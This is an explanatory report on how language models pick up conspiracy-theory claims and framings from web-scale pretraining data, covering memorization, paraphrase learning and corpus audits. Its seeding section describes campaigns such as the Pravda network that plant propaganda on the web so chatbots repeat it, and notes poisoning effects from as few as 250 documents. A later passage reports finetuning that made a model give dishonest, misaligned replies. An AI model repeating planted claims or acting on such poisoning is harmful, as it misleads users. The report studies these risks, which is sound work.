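# How language models memorize and reproduce conspiracy-theory framings

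## What a conspiracy framing is, and what it means for a model to memorize one

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, much of it from the web. The web has a lot of conspiracy material, including sites that promote the theories, forums that argue over them, and news articles and encyclopedias that report or rebut them. A model trained on this material can repeat a theory or explain why it is wrong. Researchers want to know how the material gets into a model, where it is stored, what leads the model to reproduce it, and whether developers can remove it without damaging the model's ability to recognize and respond to conspiracy theories.

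### Claims, tropes and framings

Douglas and Sutton (2023), in *What Are Conspiracy Theories?*, define a conspiracy theory as a belief that several actors have secretly worked together towards some outcome, in a matter that concerns the public but is not publicly known. Nefes, Martínez Escobar and González-Albo (2026), in *How conspiracy theories are defined*, compared 107 academic definitions and found no standard one, though most include intention (84%), a coalition of actors (75%) and secrecy (72%). Only 36% include malevolence, and only 9% include bad reasoning or weak evidence, so under most of these definitions a conspiracy theory can turn out to be true.

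A conspiracy claim is a specific assertion, true or false, that a hidden group caused or concealed something, such as "The US government carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001". A trope is a stock phrase or story element that recurs across conspiracy texts. One example is "false flag", the term for an attack that its perpetrators disguise as someone else's. Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021), in *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, give it as typical of writing about 9/11, but some people also apply it to the Gunpowder Plot of 1605.

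The framing is the pattern of reasoning and rhetoric used to support the claim. If an official inquiry concludes that the hijackers were responsible for the attacks, a writer using the framing takes this as a sign of how far the cover-up reaches. A writer can make the same argument about vaccines, with medical studies in place of the inquiry.

Campana Piva, Ashraf and colleagues (2026), in *Conspiracy Frame*, break this pattern into five elements: a plan, its secrecy, an in-group of victims, an out-group of enemies, and a call to action. They argue that conspiracy theories depend more on this rhetoric than on any particular content. Their annotators labelled 2,077 Telegram messages and agreed only moderately on which ones were conspiratorial (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Within the posts they identified as conspiratorial, they agreed much better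 on which words expressed the plan (0.81) or the secrecy (0.68). Anyone who counts conspiracy framings in a model's output has the same difficulty deciding which texts contain one.

### The CONSPIR traits

*The Conspiracy Theory Handbook* (Lewandowsky and Cook, 2020), a guide for science communicators, gives a more detailed description, listing seven traits of conspiratorial thinking under the acronym CONSPIR. In *CONSPIRED*, Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) labelled passages from conspiracy articles with these traits and used them to test whether models detect the traits and whether they copy them. They merged one trait, a standing conviction that "something must be wrong", into another, overriding suspicion, because the two are rarely distinguishable in text. The examples below are paraphrased from both works.

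| Trait | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory ideas | Holding beliefs that cannot all be true | Someone murdered Princess Diana, and she also faked her own death |
| Overriding suspicion | Rejecting the official account whatever its support | Global warming is nothing but a money-making scheme |
| Nefarious intent | Assuming that the conspirators mean harm | A hidden network wants "inferior" peoples dead |
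| Persecuted victim | Casting believers as both victims and heroes | Rich con artists prey on us, but people are waking up to them |
| Immunity to evidence | Counting counter-evidence as part of the plot | The FBI cleared the politician, so the FBI is in on it |
| Reinterpreted randomness | Reading accidents as design | Some Pentagon windows survived 9/11, so no airliner hit the building |

Overriding suspicion and nefarious intent are the most common traits in the passages that Bates and colleagues collected. Contradiction is rare, probably because a passage of about a hundred words seldom has room for two conflicting claims.

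None of these traits shows whether a claim is true. Volkswagen conspired to cheat emissions tests, the US National Security Agency secretly spied on internet users, and the tobacco industry deceived the public about smoking. Lewandowsky and Cook point out that people learned of these plots through internal documents, government investigations and whistleblowers, and they argue that conspiratorial thinking rarely uncovers a real conspiracy. The term "conspiracy theory" also has more than one definition. *Conspiracy Theories* gives a "neutral" one that covers any theory about a conspiracy, including the accepted account of Guy Fawkes and the Gunpowder Plot. *Conspiracy Narratives as a Type of Social Myth* observes that in everyday speech people use the term only while most of them do not believe in the plot, so Watergate no longer counts.

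Bates and colleagues therefore label traits without regard to whether the claims are true. For example, a writer could have correctly argued that Watergate was a conspiracy while treating every denial as confirmation. A fact-checker would accept that argument, but a detector of framings would probably flag it. The detector would probably miss a false conspiracy claim stated in one plain sentence with little of the rhetoric, which a fact-checker would catch.

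### How a model learns and produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, it takes some text and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the corpus and adjusts the model slightly to make that token more likely. Repeating this for trillions of tokens produces a base model.

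This procedure does not check whether the text is true. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model produces because they are likely in its training text. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was asked who really caused 9/11 and answered that the US government did. GPT-3 also got 1241 × 123 wrong, but that was because it had not learned multiplication well enough. Better prediction corrects the arithmetic error but does not by itself correct the answer about 9/11, because people do write that answer.

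Developers then post-train the base model on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it behaves as an assistant and declines or corrects things that a base model would continue.

All this training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from its weights for each input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to activations. For example, to test whether a model internally separates passages that promote a theory from passages that debunk it, a researcher records the activations $h$ for many labelled passages. The researcher then looks for a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is near 1 for promotion and near 0 for debunking, where $\sigma$ is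 an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on new passages, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it when generating text.

To write, the model needs a rule for picking a token from its probabilities. Usually it draws at random, and the sampling temperature $T$ controls how random the draw is. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, then

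$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose that after "The Moon landing was" a model gives 60% to "televised", 30% to "faked" and 10% to "American" at temperature $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ these become about 78%, 20% and 2%. As $T$ approaches 0, the model always picks the most probable word. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a conspiracy claim more common if it was already the most probable continuation, and rarer otherwise. Levy and colleagues varied the temperature for this reason when they looked for deeply learned theories in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model.

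### Memorized, generalized, hallucinated

Levy and colleagues sort the conspiracy text that a model generates into three groups. Memorized text has an exact match in the training data. Generalized text has no exact match but follows the same ideas as texts in the data. Hallucinated text is neither factually correct nor in line with any existing conspiracy theory about its topic. On the Moon landings, for example, memorized text might be a paragraph copied word for word from a hoax website, generalized text might be a new paragraph about suspicious shadows in the photographs, and hallucinated text might be a claim that Swiss watchmakers staged the landings.

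Generalized text is harder to identify than verbatim text. If the corpus is available, a program can search it for a memorized string. A new paragraph about shadows has no exact match to find, so somebody has to judge whether its ideas are "the same". Levy and colleagues had no access to GPT-2's training data, so they stopped trying to separate the first two groups and called both "memorized". It is clearer to distinguish verbatim memorization from generalized reproduction, and to call output of either kind regurgitation, whether or not the user asked for it. A developer can't treat generalization as a fault to eliminate, because training is meant to produce it, and a model uses the same ability to write new paragraphs on any subject.

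The three groups also fit claims better than they fit framings. Suppose a bridge collapses next week and a model writes that the engineers' report came out suspiciously fast, that somebody must have profited, and that the lack of proof shows how well they hid it. By the definitions above, this text is hallucinated, because no theory about this bridge exists. But the model learned the framing from its training corpus, so for tracing conspiracy material through a model, the text belongs with generalized reproduction, even though a search for known theories would miss it.

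### Asserting and mentioning

The words of a conspiracy claim also appear in texts that reject it. Levy and colleagues counted an output as affirming a theory only if it presented the theory as fact. By this rule, "The Earth is flat" affirms the theory, but "that the Earth is flat is a conspiracy theory" does not. Strictly, the first sentence becomes a conspiracy claim only with the usual addition that space agencies hide the truth. Throughout this report, *affirmation* means output that presents a conspiracy claim as true. *Classifying Conspiratorial Narratives At Scale* (2024) applies a similar rule to social media posts, which qualify only if they show some agreement with the theory.

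Philosophers call this the difference between using words and mentioning them, and automatic systems have had trouble with it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) paired misinformation posts with replies that rebut them. One post speaks of a "plot to alter DNA" through vaccines, and the reply repeats the phrase to deny it. GPT-4, the best of the models they tested on this task, misclassified 23% of the rebuttals as misinformation. Only some of the posts involve conspiracy theories, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But the difficulty remains, because a rebuttal shares vocabulary with the claim it rebuts, so a keyword filter will tend to catch both.

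Checking whether a text affirms a conspiracy theory also misses some conspiracy framing. A text that consists only of questions, such as who profited and why nobody has released the footage, affirms nothing but is still conspiracy framing throughout.

### Knowledge and propensity

What a model can state or use is its knowledge. What it tends to say or do is its propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. In the standard model of test-taking, the chance of success on a task is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is ability, $b$ is the task's difficulty and $a$ sets how sharply the chance rises. More ability never hurts. For a propensity of strength $\theta$ they multiply two such curves,

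$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

where $A$ scales the peak to 1. Success is now likely only while $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. They tried this on traits such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, with no conspiracy material, but suspicion seems to fit the shape. A model with too little of it would have waved away the first reports about Volkswagen's diesels, and a model with too much would find a plot behind every accident.

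Outputs are an unreliable guide to the knowledge stored in a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a base model may fail a test because it cannot answer in the required format, yet still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) treats cases where a model's output contradicts knowledge stored in its weights as lapses of honesty. A model whose output affirms that the Moon landings were faked may well contain the correct history too.

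*Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) gives a small demonstration of the gap between what models have learned and what they express. Three commercial assistants produced 300 ordinary stories and pieces of advice, none of which solved a problem by miracle or unexplained coincidence. When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the assistants supplied them in 80 to 87% of trials. The evidence is weak because one person designed the prompts and judged the outputs, and the subject was not conspiracy theories. The study also had no base model for comparison, so it can't show whether post-training suppressed the miracles or the prompts simply gave no occasion for them. Still, it illustrates why the absence of a topic from a model's outputs is poor proof that the model hasn't learned it.

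The distinction matters because a model needs knowledge to refute a conspiracy theory. By the definition in *TruthfulQA*, a model that answers "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful, but it doesn't help someone who has just read that the Pentagon's windows prove a cover-up. To help, the model must recognize the argument and know that builders had recently fitted that part of the Pentagon with blast-resistant glass. Such an answer debunks the theory with facts, which requires knowledge of the claim. Lewandowsky and Cook distinguish this from debunking by logic, which exposes the flawed reasoning and requires knowledge of the framing. Levy and colleagues likewise see no harm in a model having learned that conspiracy theories exist, but they do see harm when it fails to recognize one and writes as if it were true.

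A developer who deletes every text about the Pentagon's windows from a corpus may therefore delete the answer to the conspiracy claim along with the claim itself. The aim has to be narrower, which is to make the model less likely to affirm such claims or argue in their style while preserving what it knows about them. Whether that is possible depends on how separate the knowledge and the tendency are inside the model.

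## Conspiracy material in pretraining corpora

A conspiracy article and the fact-check that rebuts it usually reach a model by the same route. A crawler downloads web pages, and other programs extract the text, discard pages that fail language and quality tests, remove duplicates, and mix what remains with sources such as books and encyclopedias. These steps remove a lot of spam, broken text and pornography, but they don't normally check whether a page is true.

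### From web page to training text

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly releases each hold roughly two billion items. *A Golden Age* (2023), which mapped links between conspiracy sites and the rest of the web, found 309 conspiracy domains missing from the archive, but these were particularly small sites, often with only a few dozen pages.

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares reputable news sites with misinformation sites, including conspiracy and pseudoscience sites. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI-related crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, only 23% of the reputable sites disallowed any. For Common Crawl's crawler, the figures are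 40 to 50% of reputable sites and under 5% of misinformation sites. If reputable publishers keep disallowing crawlers, conspiracy sites will make up a growing share of new crawls even if they publish no more than they do now.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) tracked state media outlets in FineWeb, an open corpus of more than 15 trillion tokens of English text from Common Crawl. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, outlets under government editorial control rose from about 60% to 93% of state-media pages, mainly because independent public broadcasters opted out of crawling. By then, all state media made up only 0.19% of the corpus.

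Common Crawl saves a page's raw HTML without running its scripts, so text extraction can accidentally drop sites that load their articles with JavaScript, while keeping ordinary blogs intact. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, looked in the archive for Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites that load their articles this way. The archived pages it checked contained no article text.

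*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the language and quality filters for C4, a corpus that Google built from the April 2019 crawl. The filters keep only lines that end in punctuation, and they drop any page with fewer than five sentences or with a word from a list of obscenities and slurs. Together with other rules, they cut 1.1 billion English documents to 365 million. Conspiracy articles pass easily because they consist of full sentences and rarely use a listed word. Forum threads probably lose more text, since many posts are short and unpunctuated. Articles about Pizzagate, the false claim that a Washington pizzeria was a front for paedophiles, are an exception. The list includes "sex", so the filter would remove many articles that promote the claim and many that debunk it.

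Deduplication often removes copies only within a single monthly crawl, so an article that stays online can enter the corpus many times. Li and colleagues counted 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, and estimated that removing duplicates across all the crawls would leave 58 million. Rewritten or translated copies may well survive even stricter deduplication, because it compares wording.

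Finally, the developer decides how much of each source the model will see. According to Dodge and colleagues, GPT-3's training mix was 60% filtered Common Crawl and 3% English Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up far less than 3% of the web, so the mix gives extra weight to its articles about conspiracy theories. Some developers also finish pretraining on a more selective mix. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled both mixes for Olmo 3, an open model. Documents with a political leaning made up 6.0% of the broad web mix and 4.9% of the selective one. Political leaning is a proxy for conspiracy material, but the small difference suggests that selecting for quality does not remove much opinionated text.

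### The language of conspiracy sites

*LOCO* (Miani, Hills and Bangerter, 2021) is a corpus for studying how conspiracy texts differ from others on the same subjects. The researchers used Google to search 58 conspiracy sites and 92 mainstream ones for each of 47 terms, such as "moon landing" and "vaccine". After cleaning, the corpus contained 23,937 documents from the conspiracy sites and 72,806 from the mainstream sites, about 88 million words in all. Each document is labeled according to its site rather than its text. When the researchers classified 60 documents of each kind without seeing the labels, they agreed with 85% of the conspiracy labels and 92% of the mainstream ones.

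The conspiracy documents are longer, averaging 1,236 words and 60 sentences against 806 words and 38 sentences, so a minimum-length rule like C4's doesn't filter them out. Compared with the other conspiracy documents, the most typical ones use more words for power, deception and aggression, more "we" and "they", and more question and exclamation marks, and they express more certainty. These are ordinary words and punctuation used at different rates, so a filter that removed pages for them would also remove a lot of crime reporting and political commentary.

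Even the word "conspiracy" is a poor marker. Miani and colleagues searched for words beginning "conspir-" and found them in 3,520 of the conspiracy documents (15%) and 5,031 of the mainstream documents (7%). A filter that deleted every document with such a word would miss 85% of the conspiracy documents, and most of what it deleted would be mainstream. A keyword list would also miss a more recent article quoted by Bates and colleagues, who took many of their passages from LOCO. The article reports that two vaccinated cricketers collapsed and puts "coincidental" in quotation marks.

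LOCO gives a limited picture of the fringe because it draws on the sites with the highest conspiracy ratings and its collection ended in July 2020. *Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words* notes that some of LOCO's topics, such as the claim that Elvis Presley faked his death, lack the malicious plot that many people expect of a conspiracy theory.

### What audits have counted

In 2023 *The Washington Post* and the Allen Institute for AI ranked the websites in C4 by how much text each supplied. Google Patents came first, with 0.46% of all tokens. The Russian state outlet RT and the far-right site Breitbart were both in the top 200, as Gizmodo reported. Sites promoting Pizzagate and QAnon had also passed C4's filters, according to the extract in thinc.blog's *Climate Denial, Hate Sites Used to Train AI. What Could Go Wrong?* (2023). The ranking could not show how many pages on these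 sites asserted a conspiracy theory.

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) came closer to addressing that question in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. They had GPT-4o label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, separating pages that promote something harmful from pages that merely discuss it. Their category of "ideological harm" is broader than conspiracy theories and covers health disinformation, pseudoscience and political radicalization. It counts objective analysis of conspiracy theories as discussion.

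| Collection | Pages promoting ideological harm | Pages discussing it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, unfiltered | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| C4 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| FineWeb | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Both shares are higher in the filtered corpora. Mendu and colleagues explain that quality filters discard many shopping pages, which leaves proportionally more news, health and social commentary. Discussion outnumbers promotion by roughly three to one in all three collections, so the filters seem to concentrate both kinds of page about equally. The true figures for promotion may well be higher, because the method found only 57% of the pages promoting ideological harm in a test set labelled by experts.

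A source can also make up a small share of a whole corpus but a large share of the documents on one subject. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, closely match known state-media texts. Among Chinese-language documents that mention a Communist Party plenum, the rate is 24%. The effect is probably stronger for conspiracy theories. Many kinds of writers cover the Moon landings, but hardly anyone writes about reptilian elites except to promote the theory or comment on it.

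None of these audits counts conspiracy claims, though researchers have the tools to do so. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) indexed several open corpora, including C4 and the 211-million-document Pile, so that users can count the documents containing a phrase or combination of phrases. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes an index of FineWeb for finding problematic content.

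### One trope, four sources

Suppose a researcher searches one of these corpora for "chemtrails", conspiracy theorists' name for aircraft trails they believe contain secretly sprayed chemicals, and finds 10,000 documents. The invented figures below show how these documents might divide by source.

| Source | How the word appears | Documents | Share affirming the claim | Documents affirming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
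| Fringe sites | Chemtrails are poisoning the soil | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 |
| Forums | One user posts photographs of chemtrails, another explains condensation | 3,000 | 40% | 1,200 |
| Mainstream reporting | A politician proposes to ban chemtrails, and scientists object | 3,500 | 2% | 70 |
| Fact-checks and encyclopedias | Believers in chemtrails mistake frozen water vapour for a chemical | 1,500 | 0% | 0 |

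If $N_k$ is the number of documents from source $k$ and $a_k$ is the share of them that affirm the claim, the number of endorsements is

$$E = \sum_k N_k a_k,$$

which here is 3,070, or 31% of the raw count. A phrase search gives only the total of the $N_k$.

To estimate the rest, the researcher can group the hits by domain. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) lists 2,672 low-credibility domains and has a category for conspiracy sites, which would pick out much of the first row. Someone then has to read a sample from each group and judge which documents affirm the claim. Forums need the most reading because believers and debunkers write in the same thread.

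LOCO shows how much the source of a document can matter. It contains 1,293 documents that Google returned for "chemtrails" and 1,371 for "Pizzagate", but conspiracy sites supplied 58% of the first group and only 26% of the second. Anyone who saw only the totals would think the two tropes were equally widespread among believers. These figures are not estimates for the whole web, because the researchers fixed the number of sites, took at most 60 results from each search, and excluded forums.

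Some researchers deliberately group posts that endorse a conspiracy theory with posts that rebut it. *"Thought I'd Share First" and Other Conspiracy Theory Tweets* (2020) labelled a tweet as misinformation even if it refuted the theory, because a correction also exposes more people to the claim. This rule suits a study of exposure, but applied to a pretraining corpus it would count Wikipedia as a source of conspiracy theories.

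A phrase count can also be too low because it misses pages that describe "what they are spraying on us" without using the trope's name. Depending on the data mix, a model may also be trained on a document in the corpus several times or never. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) therefore counted terms in the actual batches of text used to train OLMo, an earlier model in the Olmo series. This is possible only when the developer publishes the training data in the order it was used.

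### Seeding the web

Some publishers put this material on the web to get chatbots to repeat it. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, often in machine translation. Most of this is broader propaganda, and conspiracy claims are only part of it.

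In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in a third of their answers. A chatbot can learn such claims in training or find a Pravda page through live search while it composes an answer. The Alliance for Securing Democracy attributes the repetition to training, but the passage of NewsGuard's report that Meduza (2025) quotes refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data". Blocking a domain stops retrieval at once but does not remove learned text from a model's weights.

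Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, repeated the test with 13 prompts and four chatbots. Only 5% of 416 answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, almost always when the prompt concerned a detail that no mainstream outlet had covered. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because search returned few other relevant sources. This is good evidence about search but weaker evidence about training, because a model that had learned a claim from Pravda could repeat it without citing anything.

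Evidence about training data comes mainly from *Pravda in the pipeline*. DFRLab found 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a complete map of its pages, which helps crawlers find them. Those 40,000 pages are a tiny share of the billions archived, but researchers have altered models' behaviour in experiments with as few as 250 planted documents. DFRLab could not test whether a model had memorized Pravda articles because the training data for the large base model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its output.

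The lab tested Llama on an RT article from January 2023 that promoted false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. Given the opening sentence, Llama continued the article almost word for word. The lab then tried Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, but could not get the model to reproduce any of it, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. So archiving alone does not ensure that a model memorizes a text. Meta may have filtered out the second site, or the model may have seen each article too few times to memorize it.

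Counts of Pravda pages can also overstate the amount of propaganda. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, matched 306 domains against Common Crawl and found nearly two million non-English documents from 2024 alone. But two thirds of the matches were in Slovak or Ukrainian, and Slovakia and Ukraine both have mainstream newspapers with *pravda* ("truth") in their names. A closer analysis classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

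Propaganda can also enter pretraining corpora through sources that developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that link to Pravda sites. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank, funded by the Israeli government, that published a hundred "reports" in nine days to make chatbots argue for Israel. The number of reports does not show whether any model learned from them.

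### Closed models

The counts so far come from corpora that outsiders can download. The companies behind the most widely used models do not publish theirs, and Meta releases Llama's weights but filters and deduplicates its data privately, so outsiders do not know which conspiracy sites these companies exclude, how often a remaining page repeats, or how heavily they weight forums against encyclopedias. Some developers disclose more. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, explains why its team filtered Russian-language web pages on subjects where Russian law suppresses dissent.

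The remaining evidence for closed models is indirect. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues tested whether commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media. Several versions of Claude and GPT could (Fortune, 2026), so their training data very probably contained the phrases. The same test on conspiracy material would be harder to interpret, because a model that completes a well-known sentence about chemtrails may have learned it from a fringe site or from the many fact-checks that quote it.

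## How training turns repeated text into learned claims and framings

When a model completes a sentence about chemtrails, its training data may have included that sentence on a fringe site, in a fact-check, or in both. Training on either source makes the sentence slightly more probable. Whether the model learns to recite a paragraph, restate a claim, or reproduce a way of arguing depends on how often the text recurs, how much its wording varies, when it appears in training, and what else the corpus contains on the subject. Nearly all the experiments on these questions use proxies such as invented facts, book passages, and arithmetic, not conspiracy texts.

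### What one update does

Each update adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a batch of passages. The loss for one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it beforehand. For a single prediction, the slope of the loss with respect to the raw score of token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. Suppose again that a model gives "faked" 30% after "The Moon landing was". A page that continues with "faked" pushes that word's score up with a strength of 0.7. If the model had given it 1%, the push would be 0.99. Surprising text therefore changes a model more, and since every prediction uses the same weights, the change also affects predictions about other things.

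Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how these changes accumulate. They resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, adding invented passages to the training batches. One passage describes the government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon. They inserted some passages once, some ten times verbatim, and some ten times in different wordings, with 100 training steps between insertions. They then tracked the probability the model assigned to key phrases in test sentences that were copied from the passage, paraphrased it, or combined several of its statements.

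Each exposure produced an immediate rise on all three tests. The rise was largest for the copied sentence and smallest for the combination. It then faded as training continued on other text. If $R$ is the share of the gain that remains, the loss between steps $t_1$ and $t_2$ after the peak is roughly

$$\Delta R \approx -a \log\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right),$$

so the model forgets as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. A fact accumulates only if the next exposure arrives before the last gain has gone. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a threshold interval, and that a model will never learn a fact that recurs less often than this, however long training lasts. They extrapolated the threshold from their forgetting curves and did not observe it directly. If they are right, a theory about 9/11 that turns up in every few batches will build up steadily, while a theory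 about one town's water tower, found on a single blog, will mostly fade.

### Copies and paraphrases

Identical copies gave larger immediate gains than varied wordings in this experiment, even on the paraphrased test sentences, but the model also lost those gains faster. In the 7-billion-weight model at the middle of the range of checkpoints tested, the decay constant $a$ for copied sentences was 0.25 after identical copies and 0.21 after varied wordings, and after 2,000 steps the two groups had reached similar levels. The lasting difference was that the model did clearly better on the copied sentence than on its paraphrase after identical copies, but almost equally well on both after varied wordings.

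A simplified calculation shows why paraphrases teach a model the claim more than the wording. Suppose the training update from document $k$ has two parts, $s$, which makes the claim more probable in any wording, and $u_k$, which makes only that document's wording more probable. After $n$ identical copies, the total is $ns + nu$, so both parts grow in proportion to $n$. After $n$ paraphrases, the total is $ns + \sum_k u_k$, and if the $u_k$ point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 paraphrases, the claim part is 100 times as large as it is for one document, while the wording part is only about 10 times as large. Real updates shrink as the model learns and don't divide this neatly, but the calculation gives the right tendency.

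In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues found the same tendency in models they trained from scratch, inserting known texts at known frequencies. When they inserted test questions in one format, the models did not get better at the same questions in another format, and sometimes got worse as the number of copies rose. On one reasoning test, the models did worse on slightly changed versions of questions they had seen than on new questions, presumably because they repeated the memorized answer when the change had made it wrong. Models trained on paraphrased biographies, however, could supply the personal details across different wordings.

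A conspiracy framing is an extreme case of varied repetition. The claim that an inquiry's findings prove the cover-up recurs in texts about vaccines, assassinations and aircraft trails that share almost no wording. By the calculation above, the effects of the names and dates on the model should largely cancel out, while the effect of the shared pattern accumulates. Deduplication would not prevent this because it compares wording.

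No study here tests that prediction on conspiracy texts. The nearest evidence comes from finetuning, the further training of a finished model on a small, selected set of texts. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematics problems and then asked it unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned replies 4% of the time after training on mildly wrong answers, and over 60% of the time after training on the most wrong ones. Internal measurements showed a shift towards dishonesty and overconfidence. So a model can pick up a general manner from narrow material that never describes it, though dishonesty is only a distant proxy for suspicion.

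### Frequency, dilution and order

Wei and colleagues' main experiment varied the size of the model (1 or 8 billion weights), the size of the corpus (100 or 500 billion tokens), and whether the corpus contained the inserted texts. The inserted texts included book passages, biographies, chats and test questions, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Random assignment matters because the texts that people copy most in an ordinary corpus may also be the easiest to learn. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

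On nearly every test, the same number of copies left a weaker memory when the training corpus was larger, so memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the corpus. The researchers also tried to tell inserted passages from held-back ones using only the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 for passages inserted once, 0.56 for four times, 0.73 for sixteen and 0.996 for sixty-four.

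Those figures make it surprising that Llama 3.1 405B could recite the RT article about biological laboratories, because 17 known copies are few in a training corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, thirty times the size of Hubble's larger one. The model's size probably helped, since Wei and colleagues' larger models memorized texts after fewer repetitions, and Llama 405B has fifty times as many weights as the largest of them. There were probably also more than 17 copies, because other sites often republish RT's articles.

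Memorization also depends on when a text appears in training. Wei and colleagues trained additional 1-billion-weight models with the insertions confined to one part of training. The finished model had not memorized the texts when they appeared only in the first quarter, but when they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on them throughout. The researchers therefore recommend putting sensitive text early. This would work for a leaked document but not for a popular conspiracy theory, which recurs in every part of the corpus unless somebody removes it from the later parts. Some developers finish pretraining on a selective mix of text, and the finding also means that whatever remains in that mix has more influence than its share suggests.

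Models may not entirely forget the texts they see early in training. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tracked passages that two open models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, had seen only once. They excluded repetitive text, gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage, and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the next 64 tokens of the original. The models never memorized the vast majority of passages. But some passages that a model could not reproduce at one point in training reappeared in its output thousands of steps later, though it had not seen them again.

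The researchers then added small random changes to the weights of the earlier version of the model, 200 times for each passage. Often at least one of the altered models reproduced the lost text, but none reproduced passages that the model had never memorized. Sampling 200 continuations at each of four temperatures did not recover the lost text, so it was present in the weights but ordinary prompting could not retrieve it.

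The models may have seen versions of these passages more than once. The filter looked for matches of 30 or more tokens, so it could miss reworded copies, and two of the published examples, a chat-room bot's greeting and a blog's disclaimer, look like stock text that would appear elsewhere in slightly different wording. Much conspiracy writing is also stock text, so the finding may still apply to it. A model that can't reproduce a hoax site's standard paragraph in its developer's tests might do so after a later round of training.

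### When accounts compete

So far each text has had the subject to itself. In a real corpus, some documents affirm a conspiracy claim and others deny it. If a share $q$ of them affirm it and the model cannot tell which kind it is reading, its average loss is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. The model matches the frequency, whatever the truth.

But a model can usually identify the kind of document from its text. In the invented chemtrails corpus from the previous section, 31% of the documents affirm the claim. A model that always predicted 31% would have an average loss of 0.62 on this question (using natural logarithms). A model that learned to predict 90% on fringe sites, 40% in forums, 2% in news reports and 0% in fact-checks would have a loss of 0.30. Training therefore rewards a model for learning both accounts and the cues that show which one is coming,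 without requiring it to determine which is correct.

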